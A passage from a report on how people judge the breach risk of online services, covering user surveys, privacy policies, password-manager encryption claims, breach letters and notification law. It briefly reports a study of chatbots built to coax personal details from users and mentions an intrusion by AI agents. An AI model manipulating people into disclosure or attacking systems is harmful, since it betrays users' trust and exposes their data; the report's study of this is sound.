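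Familiarity also seems to matter. *Understanding Trust in Authentication Methods for Icelandic Digital Public Services* (Stefánsson, Helgadóttir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 379 people in Iceland about how far they trusted eight ways of proving their identity to a public service. They trusted the national electronic ID most, even more than turning up in person. Authenticator apps, biometrics and digital certificates ranked in the middle, followed by passwords and password managers, and then by logging in through an account such as Google or Facebook. The paper suggests that people trust authenticator apps less than the ID because foreign companies make the apps, while the Icelandic government promotes the ID. Yet only 36% of Icelanders trust their national government, so they evidently judge the ID separately from the institution behind it.

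Plain passwords rank low for good reason, since a thief can steal or guess them, but the low rank of password managers is harder to defend. Ponticello, Anell and colleagues (2025), in *How Blind and Low-Vision Users Manage Their Passwords*, review earlier studies in which people who avoided these programs worried about keeping every password in one place. That is a weakness, but reusing one password is usually worse. In the earlier example of twenty services, each with a 2% yearly chance of a breach, someone who uses the same password everywhere has a 33% chance each year that thieves will copy its hash. If the maker of a password manager also has a 2% risk, the chance that thieves will copy the vault is only 2%, and they would still need the master password to open a well-encrypted one. The maker may attract more attacks than a typical service, but its risk would have to be about sixteen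 times as high to match the risk of reuse.

Some people who use a password manager distrust its maker, so they leave their important accounts out of it and let it generate random passwords only for accounts that matter little. In their own interviews, Ponticello and colleagues found another reason for limited use. All 33 participants, who were blind or had low vision, used a password manager to some extent, mainly for convenience, but many avoided the passwords it generated. Software updates had sometimes stopped a manager from working with screen readers, and some participants kept important passwords in braille. They worried about being locked out as well as about theft, and a survey that asked only whether they trusted the program would not have separated the two worries.

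People also trust some privacy tools too little and others too much. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (Shahriari and Ragan, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Abu-Salma and co-authors that found poor understanding of end-to-end encryption among the obstacles to its adoption, along with contacts scattered across incompatible apps. Someone who doesn't know that this encryption stops the service from reading her messages has no reason to trust an encrypted app more than any other, so she under-trusts it. The same review describes over-trust in private browsing, a mode in which the browser keeps no history of the session but which has no effect on data a service already holds. Many users wrongly believed that it blocked malware and stopped websites from tracking them.

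Asking people how much they know doesn't reveal who is likely to make these mistakes. *Are digital natives overconfident in their privacy literacy?* compared Chinese internet users' ratings of their own knowledge with their scores on a test. About 40% overrated their knowledge and 53% underrated it, and the ratings did not correlate significantly with the scores.

### What people knew about their own breaches

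Most surveys ask people to recall breaches, so they miss any breach the respondents never heard about. To avoid this, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, asked 413 Americans in 2020 for their most-used email addresses and looked them up in the database of leaked accounts that Zou later used in the notice experiment described earlier. They showed each affected person up to three real breaches, with a short description of each and a list of the leaked data.

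Of the 413 participants, 73% had been in at least one breach, and the average was 5.36 breaches each. They had not known about 74% of the 792 cases the researchers showed them, and were certain they had known about 18%. They had learned of 45 cases (about 6%) from the breached service itself and another 45 from independent alert services. The law may not have required a notice for every breach, and some participants will have received one and forgotten it.

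The researchers told participants that a breach had exposed their email address and asked them to guess why before showing them the details. Just over half of the 302 affected people blamed their own email habits, and 10% mentioned other insecure behaviour, such as weak passwords. Only 14% named outside causes, such as a careless company or a hacker. People whose addresses had never leaked made a similar mistake. Of their 136 explanations, 57% credited their own caution with email and 15% credited precautions such as strong passwords, which cannot stop a thief from copying a company's database.

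The 14% figure probably understates what people understood. Among affected participants, 23% blamed signing up for many sites, which does raise a person's exposure, as the arithmetic for twenty services shows. The odds that an email address had appeared in a breach also rose by 35% with each year of its age. But people who blame a breach on their own habits have little reason to think worse of the company or to move their data to a better one. Those who avoided a breach may credit their own good judgement when their email address is simply new.

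Participants felt no concern about 19% of the breaches and only slight or moderate concern about 56%. They worried more about some kinds of data than others, with 52% very or extremely concerned about a leaked home address and 47% about a leaked password. Yet their overall concern about a breach didn't vary measurably with which kinds of data it had exposed or how many. Few of the breaches involved financial records or tax numbers, so the study cannot show whether people would have reacted more strongly to those.

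Participants often thought criminals would not bother with them. One felt like "a drop in the bucket" because the breach had exposed 711 million addresses. This reasoning is weaker now that AI models can read stolen messages cheaply, because being one victim among millions protects people less.

### From intention to action

Mayer and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to take various steps within 30 days. Six months later they invited 187 of them back, and 108 answered. For each step, the table leaves out people who had already taken it before the first survey or to whom it didn't apply.

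| Step | Said they were very likely to | Reported doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the password on the breached account | 58% | 34% |
| Change the same password on other accounts | 48% | 34% |
| Review credit reports or bank statements | 45% | 69% |
| Turn on two-factor authentication | 31% | 12% |
| Delete the account | 30% | 23% |
| Sign up for breach alerts | 23% | 11% |
| Freeze credit | 14% | 5% |

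At most 59% of people who said they were very likely to change the breached password did so, even if everyone who changed it had said this. For credit freezes, the figure was at most a third. Intentions predicted who would change the password on the breached account, but not who would change it on other accounts. The notice experiment found the same gap between intention and action for reused passwords.

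However, more people checked their bank statements and credit reports than had planned to, because many check their statements anyway. A survey of intentions therefore overstates how many people will take on an unfamiliar chore and can understate how many will keep up a habit.

Participants gave 314 explanations for doing nothing. In a quarter of these, they said they weren't concerned. In 16% they thought the step was unnecessary, mostly when the step was a complaint or lawsuit. In 10% they had no account to fix, as far as they knew, and in 9% they had forgotten. Only 8% expressed resignation, the feeling that breaches would continue whatever they did.

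These figures probably make people's behaviour look better than it is. Participants reported on themselves, and some said the first survey had prompted them to check their accounts. Those who returned were also older than the original group and more often women, and there were too few of them for firm statistical conclusions.

People who know about a breach don't always act on it either. *I've Got Nothing to Lose* (Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 24 American consumers after the 2017 Equifax breach. Nineteen knew that a big breach had hit one of the credit agencies and could describe the risk of identity theft in detail, but more than half of them had done nothing to protect themselves, according to the University of Michigan's *Equifax data breach*. Few knew whether they were among the victims. The breach affected about 148 million of some 250 million adults, so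 anyone who had not checked should have assumed about a 60% chance of being a victim. Twenty-four interviews cannot show how common this inaction was nationally, but they do show that ignorance of the threat doesn't fully explain it.

### What people remember about notices

In a 2015 RAND survey of 2,038 people from a panel chosen to represent American adults, Ablon and colleagues found that 26% recalled receiving a breach notice in the previous year. In an early 2026 survey of 1,040 consumers by the Identity Theft Resource Center, the figure was 80%, and nearly 40% said they had received three to five notices.

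The rise is probably real, but the 2026 answers imply more notices than the centre counted. If 40% of 250 million adults received at least three notices and another 40% at least one, companies must have sent about 400 million. The centre counted 279 million for 2025. Letters about the huge breaches of 2024 may have arrived late, and people may have included alerts from banks or password managers. Some may have misremembered an older notice as arriving in the past year, a common error in surveys that ask about dates.

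Of the people in RAND's survey who recalled a breach notice, only 11% stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with its response. About a third said the breach had cost them nothing, and the median cost among the rest was $500, including the value they put on the inconvenience. Satisfaction with the response is little evidence of how secure the company is, because a company with weak security can send a prompt letter and pay for credit monitoring as easily as one with strong security. When asked what a company should do after a breach, respondents most often chose measures to ensure that a similar one could not happen again. No service can honestly promise that, but it can say what it has fixed.

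The survey of 208 American consumers that compared fear with anger, described earlier, also found that liking the site beforehand made no meaningful difference to who returned, as its researchers reported in The Conversation. A third of customers went back without changing their passwords, and more than half went back after making some change, so fewer than one in six stayed away, which is close to RAND's 11%. However, frightened customers leave a well-protected service as readily as a poorly protected one, so fear does not help them tell the two apart.

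In the 2026 survey, 60% of people who had received a notice reported anxiety. Mayer's participants showed far less worry, perhaps partly because they were reacting to particular breaches, often at sites they had forgotten. The centre also found that 88% had experienced a bad consequence after a breach, most often more spam or robocalls. But nobody can trace a robocall to a particular leak, and people who have just been told that their data leaked may notice calls they used to ignore.

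In Checkbook's *Don't Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026), people's reasons for doing nothing after a notice included feeling that no step would help (46%) and suspecting the notice was a scam (36%). Suspicion is sensible, because a fake breach notice is a good way to steal a password, but it also means that many people can ignore an accurate notice. The 46% is much higher than the 8% for resignation in Mayer's study, but Mayer's participants wrote their reasons in their own words, and people readily agree with a feeling they would not have mentioned unprompted.

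### What people tell chatbots

People share personal information with AI chatbots, often without thinking of it as storing that information there. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 people rated their agreement with statements on a scale with a midpoint of 50. Concern about the privacy of their ChatGPT conversations averaged 63.6, with wide variation, compared with 88.7 for the importance of privacy in general. On the whole, they did not believe their chats would stay private.

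These answers don't measure how likely people thought a breach was, even though they look like low trust, because the questions covered every way a chat might stop being private, including the company's own use of it. Worry may also have little effect on what people type. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), 502 people talked to chatbots, some of them built to draw out personal details, and people revealed more to those chatbots. The groups did not differ in their attitudes to privacy and security, so the difference came from the chatbots' design. Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT before, so inexperience does not explain it either.

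A person can reasonably distrust a chatbot and still confide in it, because the benefit is immediate. The traveller might keep a medical letter out of her cloud folder but paste it into a chatbot to have it explained. The letter may then stay in her chat history for years, though she needed the explanation for only ten minutes. The risk adds up over that time, as it does with a forgotten passport scan, so she would be safer deleting the conversation once she has her answer. As with the Enron emails, a long history of harmless questions may reveal more than the letter does.

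Surveys have covered whether businesses blame AI for breaches more than whether users do. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025) surveyed 662 owners and executives of American companies with up to 500 employees. They believed AI-powered attacks were a leading cause of breaches, almost a year before researchers recovered the criminals' logs described earlier. Few owners see the tools an intruder used, so most were probably repeating what they had heard, even if later events proved them right.

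81% of these companies reported a security breach, a data breach or both. The centre's public count implied a yearly risk of about 3%, using the smaller of the two earlier guesses at how many organisations hold reportable data. Some of the difference arises because the survey includes intrusions that expose no customer records, which the public figures leave out. The lower figure is closer to the risk to a user's data, although it misses breaches that companies never noticed or reported.

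### Whether people's estimates match the risk

Nobody appears to have tested calibration directly by asking people for the yearly chance of a breach at named services and then checking how many had one. The closest study is *Why would money protect me from cyber bullying?* (Jain, Hrle and colleagues, 2025), on insurance that pays individuals after online fraud or hacking. In 2023 the researchers asked 584 people in the United States and Britain how often they expected to suffer each of six kinds of incident, with answers from "close to never" to every year. They also asked participants to describe any incident they had experienced.

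| Incident | Expected it at least once every two years | Had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 30% | 20% |
| Online fraud | 18% | 20% |
| Cyber attack | 13% | 4.2% |
| Identity theft | 9% | 2.5% |
| Cyber extortion | 5% | 1.1% |
| Cyberbullying | 21% | 0% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that people are relatively well calibrated as a group. The two columns do rank the incidents in much the same order, apart from cyberbullying. The zero for cyberbullying may mean little, because the researchers asked about security breaches such as hacking, and few people would think to mention bullying in reply.

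But the columns measure different things. One is a forecast of how often something will happen, and the other is a record of whether it ever has. The record is also incomplete, since people don't know about most of the breaches that affect them. Mayer's lookups give a better standard. The average email address was 8.75 years old and had been in 5.12 breaches, or one every 1.7 years. A few heavily exposed addresses raise that average, and the median address had been in three breaches in about eight years, or one every 2.7 years. Only 30% of Jain's participants expected a breach at least every two years, so many people may underestimate how often their data leaks somewhere. The comparison is rough, because the lookups counted leaks from all of a person's accounts, including forgotten ones, and the participants may have been thinking only of serious breaches.

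People did overestimate the rarest incident. Nearly 5% expected extortion at least every two years, but in a representative survey that Jain and colleagues cite, about 0.1% of Americans had experienced it. This fits the finding in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated how often common ones do. If users judge services the same way, they overestimate the risk of the safest services and underestimate the risk of the least safe.

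People may also misjudge who is most at risk. *Ever-present threats from information technology* describes an analysis of a 2004 American survey in which women and older people feared cybercrime most, although young men were its most frequent victims. Fear may have kept women and older people safer by making them more careful. Jain and colleagues found that, for four of the six kinds of incident, people who had suffered that kind expected it more often. They may really face more risk, or the memory may just come to mind easily.

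The direct test would need many services. With a list of 50, the chance of seeing no breaches within a year would be 36% if each service had a 2% yearly risk, and 8% if the risk were 5%. With 500 services, about 10 breaches would be expected at the lower risk and 25 at the higher, enough to tell which estimate was closer. Each participant would need to judge only ten services. A simpler version could ask people to guess how many breaches had included their email address before looking it up, as Mayer and colleagues did. It could also list several services where they had accounts and ask which had suffered a breach, which would test discrimination as well as calibration.

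### Why surveys and records disagree

People may misremember what they did after a breach. In RAND's survey, 62% of the people who recalled an offer of free credit monitoring said they had accepted it. An official at Experian, which sells such services, said the true share is often less than 10%, and an earlier survey had found 29%. Ablon and colleagues suggest that people misremember accepting or merge several offers into one, though companies like Experian may also miss sign-ups that come through banks. When Mayer and colleagues asked participants to pick out a breach they had just read about, 42% chose "none of these". The researchers judged the question unreliable, because those participants had written detailed answers about the same breaches, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about what people recall from a year ago.

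Surveys and company records also count different people. RAND's 11% is a share of those who remembered a notice, whereas a company's records include everyone affected. If only 18% of victims know about a breach, as in Mayer's study, and 11% of those leave, the company loses about 2% of its affected customers. The study of Home Depot's sales could not have detected a change that small, so the survey and the sales figures would both be right. Counting different people doesn't explain the small losses at SK Telecom, where the whole country had heard about the breach, but switching there cost money at first.

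Survey questions about attitudes are also broader than the choices people make. Someone who says she is worried about online privacy is answering for every company and every kind of data. When she decides whether to change one old password, she thinks about that account, and she may be right that it holds nothing of value. Leaving the password unchanged contradicts her stated worry only if it also opens an account she cares about. Asking where else she has used it would be more helpful than asking how worried she is.

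## Studies of policies, labels and breach letters

People in the surveys judged services largely by familiarity, reputation and the news. Users who want firmer evidence can read a company's privacy policy at sign-up, its label in the app store and, after a breach, the letter it sends. These texts can improve users' judgement only if users read them, understand them and can rely on them.

### Whether anyone reads the policy

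McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American would need to read, once a year, the policy of every website she visited. The median policy among 75 popular sites was 2,514 words long, which takes ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. They estimated that the average user visited about 1,462 sites a year, so reading the policies would take her 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Americans then spent about 72 minutes a day online. Volunteers who only skimmed a policy for the company's street address still typically took about six minutes.

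Few people need to read 1,462 policies, though. The traveller cares about the handful of services that hold her passport scan, messages and photos. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at $4.48, so ten minutes spent reading a policy costs her about 75 cents. In the earlier example, finding out whether a service's yearly breach risk was 1% or 9% was worth $7 a year to her. Reading the policy would therefore be worth her time even if it told her only a fraction of that.

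In practice almost nobody reads privacy policies or terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented. Its privacy policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read and its terms of service about 15. The sign-up page let people accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone had to open the terms of service, but they spent an average of only 51 seconds there, and 93% accepted the terms. One clause required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and another allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. 98% of participants missed these clauses.

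In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, and 83.4% accepted terms requiring them to give up a kidney or another spare organ. In a survey the researchers cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies.

The participants risked little by clicking. They believed they were reviewing a site before its launch, they knew the account could be deleted afterwards, and a claim to a kidney would be unenforceable in court. But people behave much the same on real sites. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a study that tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites in 2007. Fewer than 0.2% opened the terms, and those who did stayed for around 30 seconds, long enough to read about 125 words.

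A few careful readers could still protect everyone else. If 2% of a million users noticed a clause about first-born children, 20,000 people could warn the others. This works for outrageous terms, but even a careful reader finds nothing to report in a vague sentence about security.

### What readers understand

Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Can't Consent* (2023) reports on a 17-question true-or-false quiz that Joseph Turow and his co-authors gave to 2,014 American adults in autumn 2022. According to the school's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, 56% of them did not understand the term "privacy policy". Many thought it meant that a company would not share their data without permission, but many companies use the policy to announce that they may share or sell it.

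An earlier Pew Research Center survey found that 52% of internet users wrongly believed that a posted privacy policy guaranteed confidentiality, and Turow found 57% in 2003. People who guessed would also be wrong half the time, so the figures may reflect ignorance more than firm belief. But a link labelled "privacy policy" reassures anyone who does believe this, whatever the document says, and so adds to over-trust.

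Better layout helps some readers. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed 293 parents the same privacy policy for a children's learning app in one of six designs, then asked six questions about it. Five right answers counted as a pass. At the end, parents also rated their own understanding and how burdensome the process was.

| Design | Passed at first attempt | Said they understood the terms | Found the process a burden |
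|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 81.5% | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 81.9% | 19.1% |
| Highlights and short explanations | 20.8% | 86.7% | 40.8% |
| Highlights, in timed sections | 30.6% | 87.8% | 24.5% |
| Highlights and explanations, in timed sections | 14.5% | 85.5% | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then a timed slide recap | 41.7% | 88.5% | 31.2% |

The slide recap did best, but each group had only about 50 parents, and its lead over plain text could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. More explanation did not reliably help, and the design with the most features had the lowest pass rate. Whichever design they saw, 82% to 89% of parents said they understood the terms, so that share hardly varied with how many actually did.

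In the three designs that let parents consent regardless of their quiz score, 97.3% of those who failed and 96.9% of those who passed agreed to the terms. Ma and colleagues had shown these parents the correct answers before asking for their decision, so some who failed may have understood the terms by then and found them acceptable. The app also posed no real risk to anyone's child. Still, when nearly everyone agrees, a company cannot tell from a customer's agreement whether they understood the terms.

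### What AI summaries can add

An AI model can read twenty policies in less time than a person needs for one, which saves most of the reading time that McDonald and Cranor measured. General-purpose models now match or beat specialised software at summarising policies, checking them against regulations and finding contradictions in them, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026). In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers and a model answered the same four questions about online shops' policies and agreed more than 80% of the time on three of them. Some of the disagreements were due to the researchers' errors, and others arose because the model had read a clause too literally or too generously.

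Evidence on the quality of summaries is thinner. *APPSI-139* (2026) found that two general models produced fragmented summaries and that a third, GPT-4o, copied nearly the whole text. But that comparison used only part of one policy, and the researchers were presenting a rival model.

The errors that matter most make a company sound better than its policy does. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) questioned GPT-4o about the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineers' association. When asked whether a user could opt out of data collection, the model said yes and suggested the unsubscribe link, which the policy offered only as a way to control how IEEE used the information. The model also left out the legal exceptions to the right to have data erased until Dewri asked for a comprehensive answer. Dewri warns that models can also turn "may" into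 "will", or imply that data is completely secure by dropping the company's own disclaimer. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and probably make such mistakes less often.

Some tools go further and grade the policy. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) describes a system that gives policies risk scores and shows users warnings, but cautions that it may oversimplify. Such a score measures how a company describes its practices, so a careless company with a well-worded policy could score better than a careful one that lists everything it does.

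### What a policy reveals about security

Companies write far more about how they use data than about how they protect it. IEEE's policy, as Dewri describes it, lists 18 types of personal data and then gives 19 paragraphs on the purposes for collecting them. Companies typically write that they take "reasonable measures" to protect data, often without defining the term, and that no system is completely secure. Both statements are true of almost every service, so neither helps users choose between services.

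Such wording does have a legal use. McDonald and Cranor explain that American regulators treat a broken promise as deception, so a company can be held to the policy it publishes. If the threat of enforcement makes the company behave better, even users who never open the policy benefit. But it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

The sections on data use are a better guide to breach risk than the section on security, because they show how many organisations will hold a copy of the data. Suppose a service and ten partners each keep the traveller's records, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach per year. The chance that at least one leaks the records in a year is then about 20%. With a competitor that shares the records with nobody, the chance would be 2%, even if both companies used the same sentence about reasonable measures.

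How long a company keeps data also matters, as in the example of the forgotten passport scan. The same calculation applies to copies the traveller never chose to store, such as a licence scan kept by a venue's identity checker.

### Whether policies and labels are accurate

Some privacy policies contradict themselves, so users can't always rely on their data-use sections. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, used AI models to search policies for promises that clashed with practices described elsewhere in the same document. In a typical case, a policy promises not to sell personal information but later describes sharing it with advertisers. A panel of three models confirmed at least one contradiction in 15 of 123 policies (12.2%). The share rose to 20.3% when Brackin repeated the search with other models and a looser filter. No human expert has checked the panel's verdicts, so some may be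 wrong.

Each sentence in such a pair can be defensible on its own, so American regulators look at the overall impression a company creates. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. In a 2022 settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora, California's attorney general determined that sharing customers' data with advertising partners counted as selling it.

App-store labels condense a policy into a few lines, and developers fill them in themselves. Brackin cites a 2023 study that compared Apple's labels with the same apps' policies and found at least one possible discrepancy in 88% of them. Brackin also cites a 2020 study that compared policies with what apps did and found that up to 42.4% of apps behaved inconsistently with their policies. A mismatch between a label and a policy can be innocent, since a company may write one policy for all its products and a separate label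 for each app, but it may also mean that the developer filled in the form carelessly. Someone comparing two apps can't tell whether the one with the better label collects less data or its developer just reported less.

Apple's labels describe what data an app collects and whether it links the data to the user, but not how well the company protects it. Google's labels also show whether the app encrypts data on its way to the company. Nearly every service now has that mark, so, like the browser padlock, it no longer helps users tell which services are more secure.

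A seal from an outside body may be no more reliable than a developer's own word. McDonald and Cranor cite a study of privacy policies in which companies with a seal from TRUSTe, a certification firm, typically offered less protection than companies without one. This could happen if companies with weak policies had the most to gain from a seal and TRUSTe required little beyond an accurate description of what they did.

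### Claims about encryption

A claim that a service cannot read its users' data should be more useful than a promise of reasonable measures, because it concerns what a thief could take or a deceived employee could hand over. But users cannot check it. The video-meeting company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016. In November 2020, months after journalists challenged the claim, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Zoom had kept keys that could let it access the content of customers' meetings. It also alleged that Zoom had stored some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days, after telling customers that it encrypted them as soon as the meeting ended. Zoom settled without paying the Commission a fine and agreed to a security programme with independent assessments every two years.

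Password managers keep a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault on the company's servers. Many companies advertise "zero knowledge" encryption, meaning that they cannot read the vault themselves. Dashlane told customers that "malicious actors can't steal the information, even if Dashlane's servers are compromised". *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption* (Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of claim at Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane, which together have more than 60 million users. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the company's server and could make it misbehave. They found 25 attacks, many of which would let the attacker recover passwords once the customer did something routine, such as logging in.

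The companies' systems did encrypt vaults on the customer's device, so the companies had not lied in the way the Commission accused Zoom of lying. But their designs left gaps that a hostile server could use. LastPass told the researchers that it does not design its product to withstand a hostile server in general and relies on other controls to reduce the risk. Customers who had read that "not even LastPass" could get at their data would probably not have guessed this.

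The researchers found twelve attacks against Bitwarden, seven against LastPass and six against Dashlane, but these counts do not rank the products by security. The researchers chose these three partly because they could read some or all of the source code, and Bitwarden's was fully available. They left out Apple and Google, which together have more than half the market, partly because they could not see those companies' code. A company that opens its product to inspection will have more published flaws than one that does not, so users who judge security by counting flaws would favor the less open company.

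The study led to repairs, and many of the flaws had apparently been fixed well before the paper was presented, according to heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based Password Managers*. In *ETH Zürich paper concerns*, a thread on the forum of the competitor 1Password, a customer writing as Fedup raised the findings. The company replied that they included nothing beyond the risks it had already documented in its public design paper. Documenting the risks is more honest than using an unqualified slogan, but a technical paper reaches even fewer customers than a privacy policy.

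The findings do not change the earlier conclusion that a password manager is far safer than one password reused at twenty services. The claims were wrong about how much protection the products gave, but customers who chose a password manager because of them still ended up safer.

### What breach letters say

People are more likely to read a breach letter than a policy because the letter contains bad news about them. Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019), in *You 'Might' Be Affected*, analysed 161 letters and other notices that companies sent to American consumers in the first half of 2018. The median notice had 1,575 words, took about six minutes to read and required the reading skills of a 15- or 16-year-old. On a standard readability scale, 97% were difficult or fairly difficult to read.

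The wording also made the danger hard to judge. Companies used terms such as "may" or "potentially" in 70% of the notices, often leaving it unclear whether the reader's own data had leaked. They stated plainly that the reader's data had been exposed in only 22 notices. In 40% of the notices, they wrote that they had no evidence that anyone had misused the data, which can be true but tell the reader little. Suppose thieves misuse the data in 20% of breaches, and the company hears about one in ten of those cases. If the company has no evidence of misuse, the chance of misuse falls only from 20% to about 18%.

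The notices' advice was too long to be very useful. The median notice recommended eight steps and gave little indication of which mattered most. Credit freezes are one of the strongest protections against identity theft, but 73% of the notices mentioned them only in an appendix. Most companies that offered a free protection service did not highlight the enrollment deadline.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues, in *An incident may have resulted in a suspected data compromise*, tested how people respond to hedged wording in breach letters. In 2022 they showed 99 Americans a letter from an invented bank, assembled from real breach letters. About 13% cited phrases such as "may have happened" and "some of our customers" as reasons to think the letter was a routine mailing. While 2% said they would probably do nothing, 19% said they had done nothing after a real letter. One participant complained that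 the letter had not identified the affected card, so there was little to act on.

Participants then read a statement in which the bank promised to protect their data better. Confidence rose among 36%, fell among 23%, and did not change among the rest. Some participants cited how common attacks were as a reason to think the bank had protected their data, but more cited it as a reason to think the bank had not. A company that mentions the rise in AI attacks in its letter should expect readers to split the same way. The survey had no group that read plainer wording, so it cannot show how much clearer letters would help. The experiment on notices described earlier suggests a modest gain, since added text raised reported password changes by about eight percentage points.

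Companies have also become less willing to explain what happened. In Zou and colleagues' sample, 93% of notices gave some cause. Not counting those that blamed "unauthorized access", which can mean almost anything, 70% named a more specific cause, such as phishing or malware. By 2025, according to the breach counts, only about 30% of notices gave such details. The two samples differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but counting methods alone are unlikely to explain it. Leaving out the cause may spare a company trouble with claimants' lawyers, but it hides evidence of whether the service is weak.

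Letters can also arrive late. *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, by Jia, Pan and Shan, covers 19,255 American breaches from 2005 to 2024. The median delay before public reporting was 30 days, and a few cases that took more than a year raised the mean to 59. Breaches by insiders took about 79 days longer to report than others. The delay is sometimes counted from when the company discovered the breach rather than when it happened, so the real exposure is often longer. During that time, people who reuse the leaked password elsewhere are at risk without knowing it. More than a third of the notices in Zou and colleagues' sample gave no date for the breach, so many readers could not work out how long they had been exposed.

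### What the law makes companies tell users

Every US state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. These usually include tax numbers, driving licences and bank details. Private messages and holiday photos generally aren't covered unless they contain such data, and most states exempt encrypted data. A company might therefore tell the traveller that thieves took her passport number without telling her that they also read her messages.

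State rules on the content of breach letters differ, so two customers of the same service can receive different amounts of evidence about it and infer different things. California prescribes headings such as "What Happened" and, since January 2026, has given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to notify people, with some exceptions. Of the notices with headings that Zou and colleagues collected in Maryland, 94% used California's. Washington State requires the dates of the breach and of its discovery, if the company knows them. Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in letters to residents.

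In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, including messages and photos. A company must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies report only high-risk breaches to the regulator, within 96 hours. The threshold for telling users would stay the same. But the regulator can currently order a company to notify people if it disagrees with the company's judgment that the risk is not high. Under the proposal, companies would not have to report breaches they judged this way, so the regulator would often not know about them.

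Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to tell affected users when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or when a severe incident has affected its security, and what they can do about it. Unlike breach letters, these notices can warn users before anyone has taken their data. The Act covers devices, apps and the remote systems they depend on, and it lists password managers among the products that need closer scrutiny. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a website, such as a hobby forum.

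The US Federal Communications Commission adopted the Cyber Trust Mark in 2024 to let shoppers recognise safer household devices. The voluntary label includes a code that links to details such as how long the maker will supply security updates. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025. Even a working scheme would cover wireless devices, not online services, and a maker with poor security could choose not to apply. The number-guessing experiment described earlier suggests that shoppers would not be wary enough of devices without the mark.

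Most of these rules do little to help users choose a service, because they apply only after something has gone wrong. But a breach letter that gives the cause and the dates of the intrusion and its discovery does help users judge the company that sent it. Discovering an intruder after three days rather than eleven months suggests that a company was watching more closely. Washington's rule provides this information, while the Massachusetts rule withholds much of it. Notices under the Cyber Resilience Act are harder to interpret, since a maker that looks harder for attacks may send more notices. The Act will make comparison easier from December 2027, when makers must state when security support ends.

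The most useful rule before a breach is that companies must state how long they keep data, which both the GDPR and California's privacy law require. In the passport example, the difference between a month and ten years was worth more than $100. But both laws let a company give the criteria it uses instead of a period, so many write that they keep data for as long as necessary. Neither law makes a company tell users which of their files its staff could open. The GDPR requires most companies to keep a general description of their security measures where possible, but they have to show it only to the regulator.

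## Case reports: services that told users what to expect

The law rarely requires a service to estimate its own risk of a breach or admit that its defences are modest. In April 2026 an administrator of LessWrong, a discussion forum mostly about reasoning and AI, came close to doing both in a post titled *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. Three other statements from that year are useful comparisons. In February, Substack, a newsletter platform, told users about an intrusion the previous October. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) about an attack on the company by AI agents. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in widely used encryption.

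### Six questions for an honest statement

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people need well-placed trust rather than more trust, and that publishing more information does not produce it. In her account, openness requires that the audience can find, understand, use and check the information. Users can neither use nor check a promise of "reasonable measures". *Five rules for evidence communication*, a 2020 *Nature* article by Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues, advises communicators to inform people rather than persuade them, admit uncertainty and say how good the evidence is.

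Applied to security, this advice means telling users which event might happen, how likely it is, over what period, which data it would involve, what they can do, and what nobody knows yet. Services are often vague about which event they mean. "Someone may get into our systems" and "someone may publish your messages" describe different events, and the second is much less likely. The period matters because small yearly risks add up.

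| Question | LessWrong, April | Hugging Face, July | Substack, February | Anthropic and OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which event? | A future hack and a possible public dump | An intrusion by AI agents | An intrusion | Mathematical weaknesses in encryption now in use |
| How likely is harm? | Dump unlikely; under 5% in a later reply | Not given | No evidence of misuse | No "immediate threat" |
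| Over what period? | Not given | One weekend in July | October 2025 | Not given |
| Which data? | 21 kinds, and probably more | Some internal datasets and credentials | Email addresses, phone numbers, internal metadata | Not given |
| What can the user do? | Keep secrets off the site; replace any keys stored there | Replace access tokens; check recent activity | Beware of suspicious emails and texts | Nothing specific |
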